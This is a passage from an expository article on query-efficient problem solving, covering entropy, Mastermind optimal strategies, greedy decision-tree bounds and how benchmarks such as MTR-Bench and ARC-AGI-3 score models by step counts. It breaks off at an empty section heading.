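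The best tree can depend on whether we want to minimize the average number of queries or the most we might need. Suppose the number is 3 with probability 0.7 and each of the other three numbers has probability 0.1. Asking about 3 first, then 1, then 2, takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 queries on average, but it can take 3. Halving always takes 2.

### Entropy and expected information gain

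Entropy measures how uncertain the solver is about the hidden instance, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_h p(h) \log_2 p(h).$$

For $N$ equally likely instances this is $\log_2 N$, so the four-number game starts at 2 bits. The expected information gain of a query is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the reply. If reply $r$ has probability $P(r)$ and leaves entropy $H_r$, then

$$\text{gain} = H - \sum_r P(r)\, H_r.$$

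Either reply to "odd?" leaves two numbers, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. For "equal to 3?", a yes has probability 1/4 and leaves 0 bits. A no has probability 3/4 and leaves three numbers, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. The gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.585 ≈ 0.811 bits.

When the hidden instance completely determines the reply, the gain equals the entropy of the reply. A yes-or-no query therefore yields at most 1 bit, and yields the full bit only if both replies are equally likely. A query with $b$ possible replies yields at most $\log_2 b$ bits. Since the solver has to remove $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty, even the average number of queries must be at least $\log_b N$.

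Naming numbers one at a time removes the same 2 bits as halving but spreads them over more queries. The first query brings 0.811 bits. Three times in four the solver needs a second, which brings 0.918 bits, and half the time it needs a third, which brings 1 bit:

$$0.811 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.918 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 2.$$

The waste is small here but grows quickly with the size of the problem. With 1,024 numbers, guessing a single number gives only 0.011 bits on average. Guessing one number at a time takes about 512 queries on average, compared with 10 for halving the candidates with each query.

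Expected information gain is a poor guide, though, when the solver is almost out of queries. Suppose the solver in the four-number game has one query left and must then answer. After "odd?", it guesses between two numbers and is right half the time. After "equal to 3?", it knows the answer a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three numbers, so its chance of being right is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Kooi (2005) proves more generally, in *Yet Another Mastermind Strategy*, that with equally likely instances and one guess to follow, the chance of success is the number of possible replies divided by the number of instances, regardless of how evenly the replies divide the instances.

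### When the next query must depend on the last reply

In halving, the solver picks each query after seeing the previous reply. Whether this adaptation is necessary depends on which queries the protocol allows.

Suppose a solver must find a hidden whole number from 1 to 1,024 using only queries of the form "greater than t?". If it can choose each query after seeing the previous answers, it can find the number in 10 queries by binary search. If it has to write down all its queries in advance, it needs 1,023, because only "greater than 1?" separates 1 from 2, only "greater than 2?" separates 2 from 3, and so on up to "greater than 1,023?".

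Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, show that even if the solver may stop as soon as the replies identify the number, a fixed list in the best possible order takes on average at least one eighth as many queries as there are thresholds. For 1,024 numbers, that minimum is about 128 queries.

If the solver can also ask about binary digits, ten queries still suffice. The number minus 1 can be written with ten binary digits, so the solver can ask "Is the first digit 1?", "Is the second digit 1?" and so on, and work out the number from the replies. No query depends on an earlier reply, so the solver could send all ten at once.

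The two versions have the same hidden instances and the same minimum of 10 queries, but they test different abilities. A model that ignores the replies when it picks its next query will almost certainly fail the threshold version within a budget of 10. With digits, a model can follow a memorised list and decode the replies at the end, so success doesn't show that it can plan from one reply to the next. A designer can check whether a task requires such planning before running any model, by comparing the best adaptive strategy with the best fixed list.

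In large versions of Mastermind, how much it helps to adapt guesses to earlier replies depends on the number of colours. *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (2012) recounts Chvátal's result that, for long codes with far fewer colours than positions, guessing at random until only one code fits the replies takes at most a constant factor more guesses than the best strategy, so the solver hardly has to adapt. With as many colours as positions, a fixed list of guesses for a code of length $n$ needs on the order of $n \log n$ guesses, while an adaptive strategy needs only on the order of $n$.

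### Mastermind in full

The ordinary game has four pegs in six colours, usually written as the digits 1 to 6. Colours can repeat, so there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ codes. A reply gives the number of black hits (right colour, right place) and white hits (right colour, wrong place), and there are 14 possible replies. Two replies can distinguish at most $14^2 = 196$ codes and three at most $14^3 = 2{,}744$, so the counting bound is three queries.

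Winning takes longer than identifying the code, because the solver still has to play it. Ville (2013), in *An Optimal Mastermind (4,7) Strategy and More Results in the Expected Case*, counts how many codes a perfect strategy tree could win against in a given number of guesses. One guess can win against one code. Thirteen of the 14 replies let the game continue, so two guesses can win against at most 1 + 13 = 14 codes, three against 1 + 13 + 169 = 183, and four against 2,380. The solver therefore needs at least four guesses.

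In fact four are too few. Apart from swapping colours and positions, only five opening guesses exist, and Kooi lists what each can leave behind:

| Opening | Possible replies | Most codes left | Average codes left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 5 | 625 | 511.9 | 1.498 bits |
| 1112 | 11 | 317 | 235.9 | 2.693 bits |
| 1122 | 13 | 256 | 204.5 | 2.885 bits |
| 1123 | 14 | 276 | 185.3 | 3.044 bits |
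| 1234 | 14 | 312 | 188.2 | 3.057 bits |

After any first guess, at least 256 codes may remain, and three more guesses can win against at most 183 of them, so every strategy needs a fifth guess for some code. *The Computer as Master Mind* (Knuth, 1976) gives a strategy that always wins within five guesses, so the solver knows the code after at most four replies. The minimum for identifying the code is therefore four replies, one more than the counting bound. Three replies would be enough only if they divided the codes far more evenly. After the guess 1122, for example, three of the possible replies each leave 256 codes, while four black hits leave one.

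Knuth's rule is to choose the guess that makes the largest possible remaining set as small as possible. In one of his examples, the solver plays 1122, 1344 and 3526, and the replies reduce the 1,296 codes to 256, then 44, then 7. Knuth's fourth guess is 1462. It cannot be the code, since 1122 would then have scored two black hits and it scored one. But it gets a different reply from each of the seven remaining codes. The table compares it with 4625, which could be the code:

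| Remaining code | Reply to 1462 | Reply to 4625 |
|---|---|---|
| 3632 | 1 black, 1 white | 1 black, 1 white |
| 3662 | 2 black | 1 black, 1 white |
| 4562 | 2 black, 1 white | 1 black, 3 white |
| 4625 | 3 white | 4 black |
| 5532 | 1 black | 2 white |
| 6425 | 1 black, 2 white | 2 black, 2 white |
| 6623 | 2 white | 2 black |

If the solver guesses 1462, it always wins on the fifth guess. If it guesses 4625 instead, it may win on the fourth, but it cannot tell 3632 from 3662 and so may need a sixth. Both choices average exactly five guesses over the seven codes, so 1462 is better only in the worst case.

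The same tension appears in the game as a whole. Koyama and Lai (1993), in *An Optimal Mastermind Strategy*, used symmetries between colours and positions to reduce the number of cases in their search for the strategy with the lowest average. The strategy they found takes 5,625 guesses over all 1,296 codes, or 4.340 per game, but some games take six guesses. Limiting every game to five raises the total by one, to 5,626. Knuth's strategy takes 5,801, an average of 4.476.

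### Why the most informative query may not be the best

A solver that picks the query with the highest expected information gain looks only one step ahead. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Someone has hidden a coin under one of nine squares, coloured as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | red | red | blue |
| Row 2 | red | blue | green |
| Row 3 | green | yellow | yellow |

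The solver may ask for the row, the column or the colour. Asking for the row and then the column always finds the coin in two queries, each of which gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. Asking for the colour gives 1.975 bits, because its four possible replies are almost equally likely. So a one-step rule, which picks the most informative next query, starts with the colour.

If the reply is blue, green or yellow, two squares remain and one more query separates them. If it is red, three squares remain, and neither the row nor the column question tells all three apart, so the solver needs a third query for two of them. Starting with the more informative question therefore raises the average from 2 queries to 2.22 and the worst case from 2 to 3. The row question gives less information by itself, but the row and column together always identify the square.

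Mastermind shows the same effect at full size. Ville compared four one-step rules with the optimum:

| Rule for choosing the next guess | Opening | Average guesses | Most guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case remaining set (Knuth) | 1122 | 4.476 | 5 |
| Highest expected information gain | 1234 | 4.416 | 6 |
| Smallest average remaining set | 1123 | 4.395 | 6 |
| Most possible replies (Kooi) | 1123 | 4.373 | 6 |
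| Full search (Koyama and Lai) | 1123 | 4.340 | 6 |

In Mastermind, the most informative opening is 1234, but the optimal strategy opens with 1123, which yields 0.013 bits less. Always choosing the most informative guess takes 98 more guesses in total over all 1,296 codes than the optimal strategy. Kooi's cruder rule, which counts how many different replies are possible, does better than the information rule. One likely reason is that a guess that happens to be the code wins the game, but expected information gain gives "four black hits" no more weight than any other reply of the same probability.

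Kooi's rule is not better in general. With seven colours, Ville found that it averaged 4.743 guesses, compared with 4.740 for the information rule and an optimum of 4.676. How a program breaks ties can also matter. When Kooi reran Knuth's rule so that it took the last of several equally good guesses in numerical order instead of the first, four codes needed a sixth guess. Knuth's guarantee of five guesses therefore applies to the tree he published, not to every tree his rule can produce.

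A model that always chose the most informative guess in Mastermind would play very well, needing at most about 3% more guesses on average than the best plan. But a model that chooses a less informative query is not necessarily making a mistake, since the best plan may do the same.

### Computing a good strategy

One-step rules can fail, and computing the best tree instead is hard in general, as Hyafil and Rivest (1976) showed in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*. Their problem is to find the tree with the lowest average depth, given a complete table of instances, yes-or-no tests and replies. Because the problem is NP-complete, no algorithm can solve it for every table in time polynomial in the table's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. According to Adler and Heeringa (2005), in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, Hyafil and Rivest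 studied the question because so much effort had gone into finding efficient algorithms.

The result is about the general problem, so a particular family of tables can still be easy, as number search is. But interactive problems are harder than the theorem suggests in one respect, because it assumes that someone can write out the whole table. A contest problem with a hidden array of 200,000 zeros and ones has far too many instances to list.

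Greedy rules, which choose the best-looking next query, are fast and have performance guarantees. Adler and Heeringa prove that when $n$ instances are equally likely and all tests have yes-or-no replies, always choosing the most even split gives an average depth at most $\ln n + 1$ times the optimum. They compute the total depth of a tree by adding up the number of instances present at each branching point, then divide each point's number equally among the pairs of instances it separates. In the four-number game, "odd?" has four instances present and separates four pairs, so each pair's share is 1. The two later queries each have two instances present and separate one pair, whose share is 2. The shares add up to 8, which is the total depth of four leaves at depth 2.

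Every tree that identifies the instances separates each pair exactly once, so the same amounts assigned to the pairs can be regrouped by where the optimal tree separates them. Choosing the most even split available keeps the amount per pair as low as any available query could. Adler and Heeringa use this to show that the amounts grouped at any node of the optimal tree add up to at most $\ln n + 1$ times the number of instances there.

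Zhuo and Nagarajan extend this kind of guarantee to unequal probabilities, unequal query costs and any number of replies. Their rule chooses the query that eliminates the most instances on average relative to its cost. It comes within a factor of $8(1 + \ln m)$ of the optimum for $m$ instances, and they note that improving on a factor of $\ln m$ is NP-hard. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026) gives a single greedy algorithm whose worst case is at most $3.65 \log_2 n$ times the best possible and whose average is at most $7.3 \log_2 n$ times the best possible. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) showed that the guarantee for the average improves a little, to a factor of order $\ln n / \ln\ln n$, when instances are equally likely and replies are yes or no.

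These factors are too large to serve as reference counts. In Mastermind, Zhuo and Nagarajan's rule amounts to choosing the guess that leaves the smallest remaining set on average. Their guarantee for 1,296 instances is a factor of about 65, while the rule's actual average is 1.3% above the optimum. The theorems limit how badly a greedy solver can do, but they are little help in predicting how well it will do on a given problem.

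### When greedy choices are safe

Golovin and Krause identified a property that makes greedy choices safe, which they call adaptive submodularity. It is a form of diminishing returns: the expected benefit of a query never rises as the solver collects more replies. If $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ is the expected benefit of query $e$ after the replies $\psi$, and $\psi'$ contains those replies and possibly more, the condition is

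$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(e \mid \psi').$$

If the expected benefit of a query is also never negative, then for any fixed number of queries, the greedy strategy achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best strategy's expected value.

Whether the property holds depends on how one measures benefit. Golovin and Krause use the probability of the instances that a reply rules out. By this measure, "equal to 3?" is worth 3/8 at the start of the four-number game and 1/4 after the solver learns that the number is odd, so the benefit falls, as the condition requires. Expected information gain, the measure researchers most often use to judge a query, rises from 0.811 bits to 1, so the theorem does not cover it.

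A strategy with 63% of the best strategy's value may also leave many candidates. If the best strategy could identify one number among a million, this one might still leave 370,000.

The guarantee on the number of queries needed to finish has been harder to establish, as *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) recounts. Golovin and Krause first claimed a factor of $1 + \ln Q$, where $Q$ is the total value to collect. Other researchers found a flaw in the proof, and a revised version claimed $(1 + \ln Q)^2$. Harris and Nagarajan disproved the revised claim with an example in which $Q = 1$, where the claimed factor is 1 and the greedy strategy would have to be optimal.

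Their example works like a search for a working battery. Each of four batteries is dead with probability 0.72. One test shows whether battery 1 or 2 works, another covers 3 and 4, and a third covers 1 and 3. A further option always succeeds but counts more heavily than a test. The three tests look equally good at first, so a greedy solver may begin with batteries 1 and 3. If both are dead, each of the other tests now covers only one unknown battery. Testing 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, covers all four in two tests. The greedy order's average total is 15% higher, and a computer search found a similar example where the gap is 30%. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) gives the bound that still holds, $4(1 + \ln Q)$.

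Greedy rules lose their guarantee altogether when queries are useful only in combination. Suppose there are eight hidden switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the solver must say whether switches 2 and 7 are in the same position. Looking at any one switch gives 1 bit of information about the hidden instance, so a greedy rule that maximizes this information ranks all eight switches equally. A rule that maximizes information about the answer also ranks them equally, because any single switch gives 0 bits about it. A solver that plans two steps ahead looks at switches 2 and 7.

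Golovin and Krause use much larger puzzles of this kind, in which groups of items jointly encode the location of a treasure. They prove that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come anywhere near the best strategy on all of them, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their framework also does not cover problems where an action changes the hidden state, such as the MTR-Bench password that changes after every wrong guess.

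### Which tasks have an exact reference count

The minimum number of queries is easiest to establish when a known strategy meets the counting bound. For example, the minimum for finding a number with comparisons is known for certain for any range.

Exhaustive search may still solve small problems that have no such strategy. A program can completely search "Find the Impostors" with a row of six people, which has at most 64 arrangements and 20 possible queries. Mastermind already required serious computation from Koyama and Lai. Ville solved the game with seven colours and 2,401 codes after years of work on the program. For five pegs and eight colours, with 32,768 codes, Ville had a strategy that averages 5.489 guesses but no proof that it is the best.

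A known optimum makes a game attractive for testing language models. *MastermindEval* (2025) tests them with Mastermind. In one mode the model chooses its own guesses, and in another it receives a fixed series of guesses and replies and only has to deduce the code. The paper describes Knuth's strategy as optimal, but that strategy minimizes only the worst-case number of guesses, not the average. A model that averaged 4.4 guesses on the standard board would beat Knuth's average but still fall short of the best possible one.

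For most contest problems, the minimum number of queries lies between a lower limit given by a counting argument and an upper limit given by the best published solution. The query budget is usually based on a solution the problem's author had in mind, often with some slack, so fewer queries may suffice.

The minimum is even less definite for free-text games. MT-InfoSeek's version of Twenty Questions has 405 targets, so yes-or-no replies alone would require at least nine queries. A solver that knew the list could do it in nine, without knowing anything about animals or places, by asking whether the name is in the first half of the list alphabetically and then repeatedly halving what remains. A solver without the list has no definite number of candidates, $N$, from which to calculate a minimum.

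All the minimums above also assume that every reply is true and informative. If MT-InfoSeek's random responder could reply "not sure" without limit, no number of queries would guarantee an answer, and the only sensible reference would be the average number needed.

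## Measuring efficiency by counting steps

A minimum number of queries is a useful reference only if the evaluator counts the model's steps in the same units. The evaluator also has to decide how to treat failed runs, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

### What counts as a step

Tests differ in what they count as a step. Fan and colleagues include the turn that submits the answer, while the contest search for the k-th zero does not. The difference matters most in short runs. If one model needs two queries and another needs four, the second takes twice as many steps under the contest rule, but only 1.67 times as many (five against three) if the answer counts too.

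A turn can also contain several queries, such as the verifier tests in a round of TurnBench. In the Codeforces problem where the solver submits all its queries together, the number of messages would always be one.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, bases its main score on a step count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as any command, move or input that affects the state of the game. Reasoning and tool calls do not count, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that resetting a level does. An agent can take many more actions than it makes calls to the model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent, SARBLOH, that writes a search program to find a route, then sends the whole route at once, and every move on that route still counts as an action.

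### Tokens, time and money

The step count is the same whether a model writes a hundred words or a hundred pages before it chooses a query. That is reasonable where queries are the scarce resource, such as when each one stands for a medical test or a laboratory experiment. But the step count is a poor guide to how much computation a run uses.

Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, gives a closer estimate of cost than counting steps, but still not an exact one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used about a third as many tokens on a set of coding tests, but its price per token was 2.5 times as high, so the two models cost about the same to run.

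Time and money also depend on how well the servers are working. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that its solver for an earlier, static set of ARC puzzles cost $38.99 per task on one test set and $19.69 on another. In the cheaper run, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors, and the paper attributes the higher cost of the other run to similar or worse failures. Failed calls take time and sometimes cost money, but they don't add to the step count.

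On ARC-AGI-3, measuring efficiency in steps gives a very different result from measuring it in money. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting cost $17,332 in one configuration, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the test set. The people who supplied the human comparison cost about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. In that configuration, Astra took about half as many actions as people but cost about 25 times as much per game.

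With the model's reasoning set to "none", the cost rose to $23,457, perhaps because badly chosen actions made the games longer.

### From counts to a score

Suppose a model attempts $N$ tasks and solves $n$ of them, using $T_i$ steps on task $i$. Let $F(t)$ be the share of all $N$ tasks it solves within $t$ steps. Let $T_i^*$ be the best possible step count for task $i$, and $h_i$ a typical human step count.

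| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Success within a budget $B$ | $F(B)$ |
| Success by turn $t$ | $F(t)$ for each $t$ up to $B$ |
| Mean turns over solved runs | $\bar{T} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{solved}} T_i$ |
| Success rate divided by mean turns | $\frac{100\,n/N}{\bar{T}}$ |
| Mean turns with failures charged at a cap $C$ | $\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{solved}} T_i + (N-n)\,C\right)$ |
| Ratio to an optimum | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{solved}} \frac{T_i^*}{T_i}$ |
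| Ratio to people | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{solved}} \frac{h_i}{T_i}$ |

Contests score a solver on whether it succeeds within a query budget, so a program that solves the problem with 3 of its 20 queries scores the same as one that uses all 20. Success by turn $t$ captures this difference, because it also gives the success rate that every smaller budget would have produced.

The mean with failures charged at a cap condenses that curve into one number. Each task adds 1 to the total for every turn at which it is still unsolved, up to the cap, so if every solved run fits within the cap,

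$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{solved}} T_i + (N-n)\,C\right) = \sum_{t=0}^{C-1} \bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr).$$

Efficiency can be measured as a ratio to the optimal number of steps only when that optimum is known. Since a lucky guess can solve an instance in unusually few steps, the fair reference is the best strategy's average over all instances. Robot navigation is an easier case. Robotics researchers use a measure called Success weighted by Path Length, which divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route the robot took and gives zero for a failure. On a known map, a shortest route exists, and a robot can't find a shorter one by luck.

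Some evaluators use a rough reference count. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tests agents on a set of mazes and sets the reference at 70% of each maze's step limit. It squares the ratio of the reference to the agent's step count and caps the result at 100 points. An agent that gets out on the last permitted step therefore earns 49 points, while one that never gets out earns none. The paper calls the 70% figure pragmatic and does not present it as a human baseline. It also records the mean fraction of steps used, counting each unsolved maze as 5, which penalizes failure much more than counting the maze as having used all its permitted steps.

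### What MTR-Bench reports

MTR-Bench reports success within a budget of 15 turns and, for five of its 20 models, success by turn $t$. Li and colleagues compare models in pairs instead of reporting mean turns, success rate divided by turns, a penalty for failures, or the ratio of a model's turns to the optimal number or the number people take.

The main results for the hardest level, in per cent of tasks solved, look like this for three reasoning models and GPT-4o:

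| Model | Fixed hidden information | Hidden information that changes | Hidden controls | Two-player games | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 28.2 | 17.1 | 20.2 | 59.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.1 | 15.2 | 32.8 | 57.7 | 29.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 25.3 | 46.0 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.9 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 22.8 | 12.1 |

All four models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't show what models can do now. The averages of o3-mini and R1 are only two points apart, but o3-mini was far ahead where the hidden information was fixed, and R1 was well ahead where the model had to work out the controls.

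The turn budget also affects the comparison. With only about five turns, o3-mini had no clear advantage over the other reasoning models. It gained the most from additional turns, especially on tasks where the hidden information stayed fixed. On tasks with changing information or hidden controls, additional turns often helped little. A benchmark that allowed five turns and reported only final success would not have shown most of o3-mini's lead.

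For the pairwise comparison, Li and colleagues took 100 problems of each type that o3-mini, R1 and QwQ-32B had all solved. The efficiency of model A over model B is the share of these problems on which A took fewer turns:

$$\text{Eff}_{A,B} = \frac{\text{common problems on which } T_A < T_B}{\text{all common problems}}$$

By this measure, R1 was the most efficient of the three models and o3-mini the least, although o3-mini solved the most problems overall. The measure's main strength is that it compares two models at a time on the same problems. But it leaves out every problem that only one of the two could solve, and o3-mini's longer runs may have helped on those. Ties also count against both models, since neither took fewer turns.

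### The flaw in averaging over solved runs

Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks in 4 turns each and fails the rest. Model B solves the same 50 tasks in 4 turns each and the other 50 in 12 turns each. B is as fast as A on every task A solves, and it also solves the tasks A fails.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 100% |
| Mean turns over solved runs | 4 | 8 |
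| Success rate divided by mean turns | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Mean turns with failures charged at 20 | 12 | 8 |

B looks half as efficient as A when we compare their mean turns over solved runs. B's mean is higher only because it includes 50 hard tasks that B solved and A did not. Dividing the success rate by the mean was supposed to correct for this, but it gives A and B the same score even though B solved more tasks.

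It can even put the better model behind. If B needed 16 turns for each of the harder tasks, its mean would be 10 and its score 10, below A's 12.5. In general, suppose a model has solved $n$ tasks in $\bar{T}$ turns on average and then solves one more in $x$ turns. Its score rises only if

$$\frac{(n+1)^2}{n\bar{T} + x} > \frac{n}{\bar{T}}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad x < \bar{T}\left(2 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

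So solving another task lowers the score if it takes more than about twice the current average number of steps. A developer could raise the score by making the model give up on slow tasks.

Counting each failure as a fixed number of turns removes the incentive, as long as no solved task takes more turns than that. The choice of number is a judgment, though. If a failure counts as 12 turns, A and B both average 8, because failing a hard task then adds as many turns as solving it. If a failure counts as 100, A averages 52. The query budget is the natural choice when most failures are runs that reach it. When many runs fail for other reasons, the number is a penalty rather than an estimate of the turns used. A plot of the share of tasks solved by each turn avoids the problem, because readers can apply whatever penalty they like.

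### Seven models on the games of Fan and colleagues

Fan and colleagues report the success rate, the mean number of turns over solved runs, and "efficiency", which is the first divided by the second. The table below adds two final columns, calculated from their figures, that give the mean number of turns if each failure counts as 20 or 40 turns.

| Model | Success rate | Mean turns, solved runs | Efficiency | Failures charged 20 | Failures charged 40 |
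|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.21% | 6.77 | 10.96 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| Claude-4.5 | 73.63% | 12.93 | 5.69 | 14.8 | 20.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 65.48% | 6.91 | 9.48 | 11.4 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.17% | 7.92 | 6.21 | 14.1 | 24.2 |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 45.49% | 13.63 | 3.34 | 17.1 | 28.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 44.08% | 7.36 | 5.99 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.67% | 10.09 | 4.33 | 15.7 | 26.9 |

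GPT-5.4 gets a better efficiency score than Claude-4.5 despite solving 24 percentage points fewer games, as in the case of models A and B. If Claude solved every game that GPT-5.4 solved, also in 7.92 turns on average, and spent about 23 turns on each additional game, its overall mean would be the published 12.93. The published averages are equally compatible with this and with Claude being slower on every game.

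The ranking of the two models reverses at the same figure of 23. GPT-5.4 has the lower mean if the penalty for a failure is below 23 turns, and Claude does if it is above.

The comparison between Claude-4.5 and Gemini-3.1-pro is much more reliable. They solve almost the same share of games overall and are within about three percentage points of each other at every difficulty level, so Claude's higher average number of turns can't come from having solved many more hard games. Claude seems to need nearly twice as many turns. Gemini-3.1-pro is ahead of both Claude and GPT-5.4 with any reasonable penalty for failure.

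Few of the failed runs reached the turn limit. GPT-5.4 had 2 timeouts and 122 format errors. If those counts cover each of the benchmark's 2,370 instances once, about nine in ten of its failures were wrong answers. Fan and colleagues describe its strategy as aggressive, quick when it is right but less reliable. The mean over solved runs reflects this speed but excludes the wrong answers it may cause.

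### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, runs a series of tests meant to measure how far AI is from human general intelligence. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the first interactive test in the series. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains to the player what the controls do or how to win.

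Here the hidden instance is the game's rules and goal, and the responder is the game program. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals.

Each game has several levels, which the player must complete in order. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics introduced in earlier ones. To limit the role of luck, the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They made exceptions for tutorials, such as the first level of the game ls20, which random play solves once in 355 attempts.

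A query in the hidden-number game only provides information, but an action in ARC-AGI-3 may test what a key does, move a piece towards the goal, or both. *ARC-AGI-3* calls these uses exploration and execution, and the score counts both. The designers also estimate the fewest actions that someone who already understood the game would need. The difference between this estimate and the number of actions in the best first attempt by a person gives a rough idea of how many actions exploration takes.

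### The score in full

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model completes the level in $a_l$ actions, the level score is

$$s_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

An uncompleted level scores 0. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the formula above. *ARC-AGI-3* prints a slightly different formula that applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's scoring rules both give the maximum as 115%.

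The weight of a level is its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. For a game of $L$ levels of which the model completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$\min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + L},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\, s_l}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}\right).$$

The left-hand term stops fast play on early levels from making up for levels the model never finished. The final score is the average over all games.

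Take a game with three levels and human baselines of 10, 20 and 30 actions. A model completes them in 10, 40 and 30.

| Level | Human baseline | Model | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 4.5 |

The game score is 4.5/6, or 75%. Without squaring, it would be 83%. The model would have scored 87.5% if it had taken twice the human count on level 1 instead, and 62.5% if it had done so on level 3. If it had never finished level 3, it would have scored 25%.

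A model loses many more points for being slow than it gains for being fast. If the model completed level 3 in 15 actions, half the human count, the squared ratio would be 4, but the cap reduces it to 1.15 and the game score rises only from 75% to 82.5%. The designers wanted to prevent a shortcut on one level from outweighing the rest of the game. A model reaches the cap once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so a model slightly faster than people can score the same as one ten times faster. For this reason, *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions.

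The designers score levels separately because their lengths differ so much. In one game, level 6 takes people about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five. A ratio based on total actions would mostly measure performance on the longest levels.

To save money, the official test stops a model that has used five times the human count on a level. The levels are sequential, so a model that is cut off cannot play the later ones either. In the three-level game, a model that needed 101 actions to understand level 2 would never reach level 3, which carries half the weight. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect of the cutoff as negligible because a level completed that slowly would score at most 4%, but this accounts only for the level on which the model is stopped.

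### The human study and the change of baseline

The human counts come from a study of members of the public, who were invited to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game they played and had never seen it before. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

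The claim that people can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person solves them all. On the 25 public games, people completed every level of a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's step count and the cap was 1.0, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Excluding the best player was meant to remove outliers. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median count among players who completed the level and raised the cap to 1.15. If an even number of players finished, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts, so with four finishers it is the third-best player's count.

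ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. Models at the time completed so few levels that an easier baseline could hardly raise their averages. The effect on a capable player could be much larger. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15. A model that needs 15 would score 44% on that level under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

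### Squaring the ratio

On the forum LessWrong, momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the score punishes below-human play quadratically "for no reason", and argues that this makes it informative mainly when a model is already close to human performance. The arithmetic supports this. Halving the number of actions from ten times the human count to five times raises a model's level score only from 1% to 4%, while halving it from twice the human count to the human count raises the score from 25% to 100%.

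The designers squared the ratio to separate near-human play more clearly from much worse play. Under a plain ratio, a model that took twice as many actions as people would still get half marks. They also wanted to keep brute force from earning much credit. An agent that tries everything can eventually complete some levels, and a plain ratio would give it 10% if it took ten times as many actions as people.

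This is a good argument for a steep penalty, but not for an exponent of exactly 2. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) claims to be the first formal account of the quadratic penalty, but it appeared after the designers had chosen that penalty.

Squaring also favors uneven performance, which is harder to defend because a test of general ability probably should not do this. Suppose two levels have equal weight. One model takes as many actions as people on the first level and five times as many on the second, so its ratios are 1 and 0.2. Another model has a ratio of 0.6 on both levels. Their average ratios are equal, but after squaring, the uneven model scores 52% and the steady one 36%.

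### Which people to compare with

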